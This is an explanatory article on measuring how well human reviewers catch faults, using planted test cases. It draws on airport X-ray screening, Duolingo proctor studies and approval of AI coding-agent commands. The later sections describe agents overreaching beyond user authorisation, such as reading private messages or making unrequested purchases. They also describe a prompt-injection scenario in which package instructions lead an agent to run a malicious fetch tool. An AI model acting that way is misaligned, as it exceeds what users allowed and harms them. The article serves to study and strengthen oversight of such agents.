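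In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) deliberately shifted the decision threshold of 31 professional screeners inspecting simulated X-ray images. For half of the test, the screeners were told to decide as they would at work, and for the other half, to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed how often they rejected bags. Among the other 21, the hit rate for familiar kinds of threat rose from 79% to 90%, and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%.

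If only the threshold had moved, d′ should have stayed the same, but it fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Sterchi and colleagues attribute this to an assumption behind d′, that suspicion varies as much among bad cases as among sound ones. Some threats are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so suspicion probably varies more among bags that contain one. A related measure allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

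Here s is the standard deviation for sound cases divided by the standard deviation for bad ones. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier research, d_a was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the strict one, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with that value alongside d′ when a fuller analysis isn't possible.

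The strict instruction also raised screeners' average time for correctly clearing a harmless bag from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds, so it may have changed more than their threshold. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how often they looked at the threat, which suggests that the instruction mainly changed how they decided rather than how well they searched.

People who approve commands may have a different value of s. Small samples can also produce a hit rate of 100%, which makes both measures infinite. Sterchi and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. Most organisations can probably manage with the two separate rates, as long as they are suspicious when one rate improves and the other gets worse.

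### How reliability grows with the number of cases

If a manager wants to compare reviewers, the scores must mostly reflect real differences between them and not luck. *Reliability* measures how far they do. Classical test theory treats every observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from their true scores:

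reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between reviewers and 30% is noise. True scores can't be observed, but one can estimate reliability by splitting each reviewer's honeypots into two halves and correlating the two scores. If reviewers who do well on one half also do well on the other, the scores are consistent.

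Longer tests are more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Solving for k gives the extra length that a target requires:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

If 100 honeypots give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 requires multiplying that number by (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71, to about 171 honeypots. Reaching 0.9 requires multiplying it by (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86, to about 386. A reviewer who decides 100 cases a day at a seeding rate of 3% sees three honeypots a day, and would need about 34 working days to reach 0.7, 57 to reach 0.8 and 129 to reach 0.9. These times apply if all the honeypots are faulty. If half are sound cases, a score that uses only the misses takes twice as long.

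The 40 imaginary cases in the pooling example have the same origin. The pooling formula weights a person's own answers by n / (n + C), which in this model is the reliability of a score from n honeypots. A reliability of 0.7 at 100 honeypots corresponds to a C of about 43. With only 20 honeypots, the reliability would be about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the estimate should come from the team.

### Four years of scores from one airport

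The figure of 100 cases comes from the largest body of evidence on the subject. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed TIP results from cabin baggage screening at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The data covered 728 screeners and 1,199,838 TIP events (single projections, each recorded as a hit or a miss), at a seeding rate of 2.9%.

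Classical test theory assumes something like an exam, but TIP's projections are random, so no two screeners get the same test. The researchers therefore had reason to doubt that the theory would fit. To check, they paired each screener's consecutive events, randomly split each pair between two halves, correlated the halves across screeners, and averaged the correlation over 10,000 repetitions. They did this for samples of different sizes, and reliability grew with sample size almost exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

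In the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, screeners needed between 93 and 123 events for a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues summarise this as approximately 100. The number then increased:

| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Events needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener had 345 events in a half-year, but the workload was uneven. In the last half-year, 53% of the screeners had too few events to reach a reliability of even 0.7, and none had enough for 0.9. Buser and colleagues cite textbook advice that 0.7 is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, while a score with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally exceed 0.9.

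Reliability fell even though the random error in the scores was shrinking. This was a ceiling effect, in which the real differences between screeners shrank faster than the error did as the average hit rate rose above 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled or simply got to know the images, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

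Reliability can be low even when individual scores are precise. If every reviewer had the same true miss rate, reliability would be zero however many honeypots they answered, yet each person's rate could be known accurately. The standard error is a better measure for an organisation that cares about the rate itself. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If hit rates across a team have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is about 3.3 points. A measured hit rate of 80% then has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%.

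Before this study, the main evidence suggested that TIP was much less reliable. In the cabin study by Hofer and Schwaninger, screeners' hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven months. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months were 0.32 to 0.58, and Hofer and Schwaninger concluded that the data were too unreliable for assessing individuals. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, however, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

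Buser and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not consider the number of events directly or correct for each half containing only part of the data. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 raises the highest correlation from 0.58 to about 0.73 and the cabin correlation from 0.33 to about 0.50, so the cabin scores were perhaps slightly less weak than they first appeared.

Hofer and Schwaninger suggest two explanations for the contrast between cabin and hold baggage. The cabin screeners' performance had probably reached the ceiling, and the cabin system varied the difficulty at random, while every hold image kept the same threat in the same place in the same bag. The later study favours the ceiling explanation, because it found usable reliability with random placement as long as the images were hard enough.

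The 100-case requirement may not apply to people who approve an agent's commands. The number needed depends on how hard the cases are and how much the reviewers differ, so each organisation should run the split-half calculation on its own results before relying on anyone's score.

### Whether the scores predict performance on real items

A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport put real prohibited items in their baggage and tried to get them past the screeners. The screeners caught 79% of them.

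The odds that a screener passed a covert test rose by nearly half for each increase of one standard deviation in the screener's TIP hit rate. The article gives the odds ratio as 1.481 in its text and 1.463 in its table of results, and the table's figure matches the underlying coefficient. Given the average detection rate of 79%, a screener one standard deviation above the mean in TIP would detect about 85% of covert tests, and a screener one below would detect about 72%.

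The article also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with both 1,184 and 1,194 covert tests, and both 468 and 474 screeners. The larger figures may be left over from an earlier analysis of the same data in the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which has 1,194 tests and 474 screeners. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

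This is good evidence that TIP scores are related to real detection, but both results count only hits, so the association could reflect readiness to reject bags as well as skill. Buser and colleagues could not test this, because the system stored only total counts of other rejections, and many of those were for oversized liquids or electronics that passengers had failed to take out of their bags. The explanation may not matter much for the airport's immediate purpose of catching weapons, but it matters a good deal to an organisation that would have to deal with the extra false rejections.

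For each covert test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the six months before and the six months after. The analysis therefore shows that the two kinds of performance are correlated, but not that an airport could have predicted the covert test result.

TIP scores are a better guide to ranking than to actual hit rates. Hit rates were higher on TIP than in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of real threats. Similarly, a developer's miss rate on honeypot commands may be useful for comparing months or teams but still underestimate how many real errors get through.

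Earlier evidence on this question was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly examined whether a 72-image tablet test could predict how well American airport screeners performed at work, and reported that it could. According to Buser and colleagues, the study's TIP and covert-test results correlated at 0.31 in one analysis and not at all in a second data set, and the researchers concluded that the validity of TIP was unclear. Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses the performance of security staff, so the favourable result for the tablet test should be treated with some caution.

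We can expect weak correlations here even if TIP is a good measure. Noise in either score hides part of the relationship, so the highest correlation we can expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Covert tests are expensive, and the screeners in Buser and colleagues' analysis had an average of only 2.5 each. If TIP scores have a reliability of 0.7 and a handful of covert tests has a reliability of 0.2, two measures of the same ability would correlate at only about √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.37. A result of 0.31 would then be close to the maximum, and a smaller or noisier sample could easily produce a result near zero. The main advantage of Buser and colleagues' study is its size, because data from hundreds of people can reveal a relationship that would be invisible in any one person's record.

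### Allowing for the difficulty of the cases

Reviewers who get harder honeypots will miss more of them. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, half of the threats were items the screeners knew from training and half were new to them. Under the normal instruction, they missed 21% of the familiar items and 42% of the new ones.

Two developers who both miss 21% of easy commands and 42% of hard ones can have different measured miss rates simply because of which honeypots they happen to get. A developer who gets 16 easy honeypots and 4 hard ones can expect a miss rate of about 25%, while one who gets 4 easy and 16 hard can expect about 38%.

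The simplest remedy is to give every reviewer the same number of cases at each level of difficulty. Where that isn't possible, the organisation can calculate a reviewer's miss rate at each level and combine the rates using fixed weights. With equal weights, both developers have a combined miss rate of 0.5 × 21% + 0.5 × 42%, or about 32%. Weighting makes the result less precise, because half of the second developer's score now depends on four easy commands. With several hundred answers, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of every case and the ability of every reviewer together. This makes better use of the data but is harder to explain to reviewers.

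Random assignment eventually evens out these differences, and the reliability figures from the airport already include the noise they cause, so matching should reduce the number of honeypots a comparison needs. Matching conflicts somewhat with measuring the team, which works better with a wide variety of cases. One compromise is to give everyone different commands from the same difficulty levels.

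The difficulty levels should be based on evidence as well as the designer's impression, since the designer already knows where the planted error is. Once enough people have reviewed a case, the miss rate across all of them is a reasonable guide to its difficulty. An estimate of how many real errors get through should weight each level by its share of real errors. An organisation rarely knows those shares, but it can at least keep the weights constant from one period to the next.

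Constant weights also help when the library changes. If an organisation follows the airport advice and replaces its easiest cases, the overall miss rate will rise even if everyone works as well as before. The organisation can tell whether harder cases or worse reviewing caused a rise if it keeps some older cases in use and shows them only to reviewers who haven't seen them.

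## Why a high approval rate says little about the quality of review

An approval rate is much easier to obtain than a miss rate, because any log of decisions already contains it. But a rate of 97% is not enough on its own to conclude either that the agent works well or that nobody is reading the prompts.

### What moves the approval rate

If p stands for prevalence, f for the false rejection rate and m for the miss rate, the earlier formula for the approval rate becomes

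approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m

Suppose 1% of commands are faulty and the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. If the reviewer catches every fault, the approval rate is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.0%. If the reviewer misses 90% of the faults, it is 97.9%. The approval rates of an excellent reviewer and a nearly useless one therefore differ by less than one percentage point, and this gap can never be larger than the share of commands that are faulty.

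False rejections affect the approval rate far more than missed faults do, because 99% of the commands in the queue are sound. A reviewer who misses 90% of the faults and wrongly rejects 2.9% of sound commands has the same 97.0% approval rate as the reviewer who catches every fault.

The approval rate does become informative when faults are common. A reviewer can't catch more faults than the number of cases they reject, so

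m ≥ 1 − (1 − approval rate) / p

If 10% of commands are faulty and a reviewer approves 97% of all commands, the reviewer has caught at most 30% of the faulty ones. If 3% or fewer are faulty, a reviewer with the same approval rate could have caught all, some or none of them. An organisation also has to estimate the share of commands that are faulty, for instance by having experts re-examine a random sample of real cases.

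*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that gives real figures for every term in the formula. The participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. The user's task required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody asked for.

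One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another group of 44, a language model let eight of the required actions through and referred the other ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The approval rates and the second group's false rejection rate below follow from Yan's published averages.

| | Person decides every action | Person decides only referred actions |
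|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 |
| **Prevalence of overreach** | 39% | 70% |
| **Miss rate** | 40% | 46% |
| **False rejection rate** | 6% | 11% |
| **Approval rate** | 73% | 59% |

The second group approved a much smaller share of the actions it reviewed but let through slightly more of the overreach, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its approval rate was lower mainly because the model had taken most of the sound actions out of the queue. A manager who compared only the approval rates might have concluded that the second group was protecting users better.

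The 40% miss rate depends on Yan's definition of an error, which is approving something the task did not require. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. Without that action, the group's miss rate is 32%.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

Anyone who relies on review wants to know how likely it is that an approved case is faulty. Faulty approvals make up p × m of the queue and all approvals make up the approval rate, so

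share of approved cases that are faulty = p × m / approval rate

Suppose again that p = 1% and f = 2%, with a miss rate of 86.4%, as Anthropic measured in the experiment described below. The share of approved commands that are faulty is then 0.00864 / 0.9788, or about 0.88%, compared with 1% without review. In a queue of 10,000 commands, the reviewer stops about 14 of the 100 faulty ones and leaves 86 among the 9,788 approved. Of the 212 rejections in the log, 198 would be of sound commands, although the total might suggest that the reviewer was doing a reasonable amount of work.

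With a miss rate of 10%, the share falls to about 0.10%. An approved command is then nearly nine times less risky, but the approval rate has only dropped from 97.9% to 97.1%.

An approval is evidence that a case is sound only if the reviewer rejects faulty cases more often than sound ones. Someone who rejects 2% of commands at random has a miss rate of 98% and a false rejection rate of 2%, and 1% of what they approve is faulty, the same share as without any review. Likewise, if a reviewer catches 13.6% of faulty commands, their approvals are informative if they reject only 2% of sound commands, but not if they reject 13.6% of those too.

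### Reading the approval rate together with honeypot errors

An approval rate can have several explanations, and honeypot results help to tell them apart. The table shows four invented queues, one for each combination of high or low approval with few or many honeypot errors. This assumes that the honeypots resemble real cases, so that reviewers' errors on them match their errors on real work.

| | Prevalence | False rejection rate | Miss rate | Approval rate | Faulty share of approved cases |
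|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High approval, few errors** | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 98.6% | 0.05% |
| **High approval, many errors** | 2% | 1% | 85% | 98.7% | 1.7% |
| **Low approval, few errors** | 30% | 2% | 10% | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| **Low approval, many errors** | 2% | 30% | 60% | 69.8% | 1.7% |

A reviewer who approves nearly everything and makes few errors may simply be receiving good input. In that case there is no reason to demand more rejections, but the review may still not be worth the effort, since this reviewer stops only 45 faults in 10,000 cases. The error rate could also be low because the honeypots are too easy or too recognisable.

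When approval is high and reviewers miss many honeypots, review is not working as a safeguard against the kinds of fault the honeypots contain. Real faults of the same kind would mostly get through, and the approval rate would not show this. This doesn't establish that any harm has occurred, because the agent may happen to make very few real faults.

A high approval rate does not show that reviewers are careless, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who approves that command may have read every word on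 the screen. Telling them to pay more attention would not help, and the better remedy is a prompt that describes what the script will do.

A low approval rate with few honeypot errors suggests that the reviewer is competent and the input is poor. The approved work may still be worse than in a queue with bad reviewers. In the table, 4.2% of the cases approved by the competent reviewer are faulty, compared with 1.7% for the reviewer who misses 85% of faults, because the competent reviewer received 15 times as many faults per case. Honeypot errors measure how well reviewers catch faults, but the quality of the approved work also depends on what the agent sends them.

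When a reviewer approves few commands and makes many errors, the type of error matters. A reviewer who makes many false rejections but few misses is probably too strict, and could require less proof before approving. The reviewer in the table rejects 40% of faulty commands and 30% of sound ones, so they can barely tell the two apart. Requiring more or less proof would only exchange one kind of error for the other, so this reviewer needs training or better information.

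### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts in its March 2026 engineering post, and 97% in the August announcement that made automated checking the default. The rate may have risen because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, because users checked commands less carefully, or because they rejected fewer harmless ones. Anthropic may also have calculated the rate differently.

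Both figures leave out commands that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If people exempt mainly the commands they trust, the commands that still produce prompts should be somewhat riskier than the agent's commands in general, which makes a 97% approval rate a little more worrying. But many of these rules cover almost any command, so it is hard to know which commands people no longer review.

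Anthropic concluded from the 97% approval rate that many users were approving prompts by reflex, though it accepted that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. When most commands are safe, a reviewer who catches every dangerous one can have the same approval rate. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones, they still approve about 97% overall.

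Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, and that may well be right. But users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so we can't tell whether they catch the bad plans without planting faults in some.

Claude Code users probably reject some of the 3% of prompts they turn down to redirect the agent, not because the action is dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

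Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these decisions for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A log with only "accept" and "reject" does not record how much a rejection covered or whether an approval came from preference or fatigue.

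### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out what users would do with a dangerous command, but described the work as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

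The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that the check allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
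| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

About one in ten of the commands (110) got past both the tester and the check. Using both would have stopped the other 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The table offers little support here for the common argument that human review is a second layer that catches what software misses. If the testers' catches had been independent of the check's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They caught six (5%, Wilson interval about 2% to 11%). The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

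Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 or more prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

### How far the result reaches

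These testers clearly missed most of the dangerous commands. The Wilson interval for the main figure, 143 out of 1,053, is about 12% to 16%, so chance variation is too small to change that conclusion. It is less clear whether developers at work would also miss most of them.

The testers were not working in their own codebases. A tester who approves a command that would wipe a project built last week for an experiment loses nothing, and some may have assumed that the environment was disposable. A developer with a year's work on the same disk has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real faults can be as ambiguous as the branch deletion from Anthropic's incident log. Of these differences, I expect the lack of anything at stake to matter most.

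Even so, high stakes do not reliably make people careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. If developers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

One honeypot per person is enough to estimate the group's miss rate, but not to determine how the misses are distributed among testers. Every tester may have had roughly a 14% chance of noticing the command, or a careful 14% may have been able to catch almost any such command while everyone else would have caught almost none. In the second case, an organisation could send the riskiest commands to the careful minority.

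Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they also rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, their approvals carried no information. That seems unlikely, because users in production reject only 3% of all prompts. If the testers' false rejection rate was about 3%, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing.

The automated check could also have scored well by blocking indiscriminately, since software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its March post, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls made by its employees. Indiscriminate blocking is therefore very unlikely to explain the 89% score, although Anthropic has changed the check since then and the two figures come from different kinds of commands.

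The March post also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check was "arguably a regression". This is compatible with the August experiment, which suggests that few people review that carefully.

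Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. The August announcement also promotes longer unattended sessions and reports that business customers who adopted the automated mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which somewhat reduces this concern, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to publish.

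It offers one piece of evidence from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. This evidence agrees with the experiment's result but supports it only weakly.

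### Independent responses

The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had reported that, in tests it commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on. Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

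Willison described an attack he doubted any version of the check could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, but the tool that fetches them is malicious. A human reviewer would probably approve this command too, because it looks like ordinary preparation. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm, which reduces the damage from a fault whether or not anyone catches it.

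No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment with the testers. Yan's study is the nearest comparison, and its participants did much better, blocking about 60% of overreach when they decided on every action. But they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A developer who faces one dangerous shell command among dozens of harmless ones has a harder job. The two results suggest that human reviewers can catch a useful share of faults under favourable conditions, and that the testers' 13.6% is not a fixed rate.

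### Whether review is worth its cost

A reviewer with a high miss rate may still be worth having if faults are expensive and review is cheap. The average value of reviewing one case is

value per case = p × (1 − m) × L − T − (1 − p) × f × C

Here L is the loss avoided by catching a fault, T is the cost of the reviewer's time, and C is the cost of a false rejection. The first term counts the faults caught, and the other two subtract the cost of catching them.

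People who decided on every action in Yan's experiment spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At $90 an hour, each prompt costs 20 cents to review. Suppose a false rejection costs $2 in delay, 1% of commands are faulty, and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound ones. The table compares a quick reviewer, who takes 8 seconds and misses 86.4% of faults, with a hypothetical careful reviewer, who takes a minute and misses 10%.

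| Loss avoided per fault caught | Quick review, value per case | Careful review, value per case |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$0.10 | −$0.64 |
| $1,000 | $1.12 | $7.46 |
| $10,000 | $13.36 | $88.46 |

With these figures, both kinds of review start to pay for themselves when a fault costs somewhat more than $170. Below that, careful review wastes more money than quick review, but well above it, careful review is worth more than six times as much. An organisation should therefore have reviewers focus on commands that could do expensive damage, and let commands run without a prompt when any damage would be cheap and reversible. Developers already seem to make a similar distinction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% did so when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

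The value of review also depends on what other safeguards exist. If an automated check has already screened the commands, the human reviewer adds only the faults that the check missed. In Anthropic's experiment, that was six out of 1,053. At the same costs, quick review would pay for itself only if a fault cost at least about $4,200, though because six is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $1,900 to $9,200. That threshold is still low for a command that could delete a production database.

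The formula assumes that having a reviewer doesn't change how much a missed fault costs, but miscalibrated review breaks this assumption. Suppose a missed fault costs $1,000, which makes quick review worth $1.12 per case. Now suppose a manager who trusts the approvals stops paying for frequent backups, and the cost of a missed fault rises to $1,200. The extra loss is 0.00864 × $200, or $1.73 per case. Leaving aside the money saved on backups, the organisation is 61 cents per case worse off than if it had kept the backups and reviewed nothing.

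## Testing whether reviewers defer to an AI's verdict

A reviewer who approves a dangerous command may not have recognised the danger, or may have noticed something odd and trusted the agent anyway. Both count as misses in an ordinary honeypot case. To measure how much reviewers rely on the AI, an organisation can take a case with a known correct answer, attach a false AI verdict, and see whether the reviewer upholds it.

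### The false-verdict design

An AI's false verdict can be an alarm on a sound case or an all-clear on a faulty one. Testing reviewers on one kind reveals little about how they handle the other, because a reviewer may check alarms carefully but accept all-clears without checking. False all-clears can make reviewers miss many more faults. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly reported no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers.

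Reviewers also make mistakes when they see no AI verdict, so the test needs a baseline. If reviewers wrongly condemn 10% of sound cases with no verdict attached and 45% of the same cases with a false alarm attached, the alarm accounts for 35 percentage points. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made this comparison with nine readers, who each read 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

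When a case has several possible answers, the specific mistake a reviewer makes can also help show whether they deferred to the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors in training, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The baseline matters more when reviewers can only approve or reject, because they have just one way to be wrong.

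Even if a test clearly shows that reviewers defer to an AI, they may defer to human advice too. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This makes little difference to an organisation that wants to know how many of the AI's errors its reviewers let through, but it suggests that warning people about AI in particular may miss part of the problem.

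### Fake cheating alerts in a real exam

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that people use for university admissions and visas. Proctors check each recording after the exam, with help from several AI detectors. One detector looks for copy-typing, or transcribing text from another source instead of composing it. It analyses how long the test taker holds each key and pauses between keys. It wrongly flags an estimated 1% of people who weren't copy-typing. When the detector flags someone, a proctor watches the video and decides whether to uphold the alert.

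In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, all of Duolingo, tested how well this safeguard works. For each of two studies, they randomly chose 170 sessions in which the detector had raised no alert, proctors had found no misconduct, and nobody had asked for a second review. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the studies could not affect them. The researchers attached a fake copy-typing alert to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them.

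In the first study, in early 2025, proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. They upheld the other half, each of which accused someone of cheating whom both the detector and an earlier review had cleared. Because the proctors were reviewing the alerts, this is a miss rate of 50%, although a "miss" here means upholding an accusation against an innocent person.

Duolingo revised its guidelines for proctors in March. It had previously told them to look in the video for suspicious behaviour such as irregular typing, unusual body movements or irregular eye movements. It dropped irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to apply the flag if they saw nothing suspicious. Dropping the typing criterion was probably important, because the detector's alert already indicated irregular typing, and a proctor who "confirmed" it by noticing the same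 thing added hardly any independent evidence.

In the second study, in July, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts, a statistically significant increase (p = .001). If proctors treat the detector's real false alarms as they treated the fake alerts, the share of honest test takers flagged for copy-typing would fall from about 5 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

### Whether the new guidelines let more cheating through

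Over the same period, the share of genuine alerts that proctors rejected rose from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues call this a trade-off in which proctors protect more honest people but dismiss more valid alerts. They acknowledge that they don't know which of the genuine alerts were correct, and the conclusion depends entirely on that.

If every genuine alert was correct, proctors wrongly dismissed 9 in 100 before the change and 13 in 100 afterwards, so four more cheats escaped per 100 genuine alerts. Even on this assumption, the proctors didn't simply become more willing to reject every alert, because d′, which measures how well they told correct alerts from false ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.7.

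Now suppose that 18 of every 100 genuine alerts were false, and that proctors rejected these at the same rate as the fake alerts and never rejected a correct one. They would have rejected 50% of the 18, or 9, under the old guidelines and 71%, or about 13, under the new ones. These numbers match the published figures. The revision would then have spared about four more innocent people per 100 alerts without clearing anyone who was guilty.

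The truth is probably in between, since proctors are unlikely to confirm every correct alert. Duolingo could measure how often they do by planting alerts on sessions where someone really was copy-typing, for instance with staff acting as test takers. Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct in future work.

### Other reasons for caution

The two studies ran five months apart, and all proctors switched to the new guidelines together. Anything else that changed in between, such as the proctors' experience or the design of the exam, could have contributed to the improvement. The detector rated the sessions about equally innocent in both studies, which removes one alternative explanation. A stronger design would give the new guidelines to a random half of the proctors and compare the halves over the same weeks.

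A fake alert also differs from a real mistake by the detector. The detector had given these sessions very low scores, so the typing presumably looked like ordinary composition. In a real false alarm, the person's typing does look odd, and their behaviour on video may too. Proctors may find those alerts harder to reject, in which case the 50% and 71% are too optimistic.

Finally, a few of the 170 test takers with certified scores may have cheated without anyone noticing, but it is hard to believe that half of them did.

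### Results by nationality

Belzak and colleagues also compared three groups of test takers. The "Western" group consists of Americans, Canadians and French people. The table gives the share of fake alerts that proctors correctly rejected, with counts calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Test takers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| **Western** | 17 of 25 (68%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
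| **Chinese** | 5 of 28 (18%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| **Indian** | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

In the first study, proctors upheld fake alerts against about four in five innocent Chinese test takers and about one in three innocent Western ones. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance (p < .001). Someone who saw only the 50% average would not know that the review worked tolerably for Western test takers and hardly at all for Chinese ones.

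The later results are harder to interpret. Rejections for Chinese test takers rose significantly, but the increases for the Western and Indian groups could be due to chance (p = .104 and p = .303). The paper's discussion calls the Western increase significant, which its results contradict. The gap between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer significant in the second study, but with only 17 Chinese test takers, a real gap of 16 points could easily fail to reach significance, so this isn't evidence that the gap has closed. The gap between the Indian and Western groups became significant, although it barely changed, from 28 points to 29.

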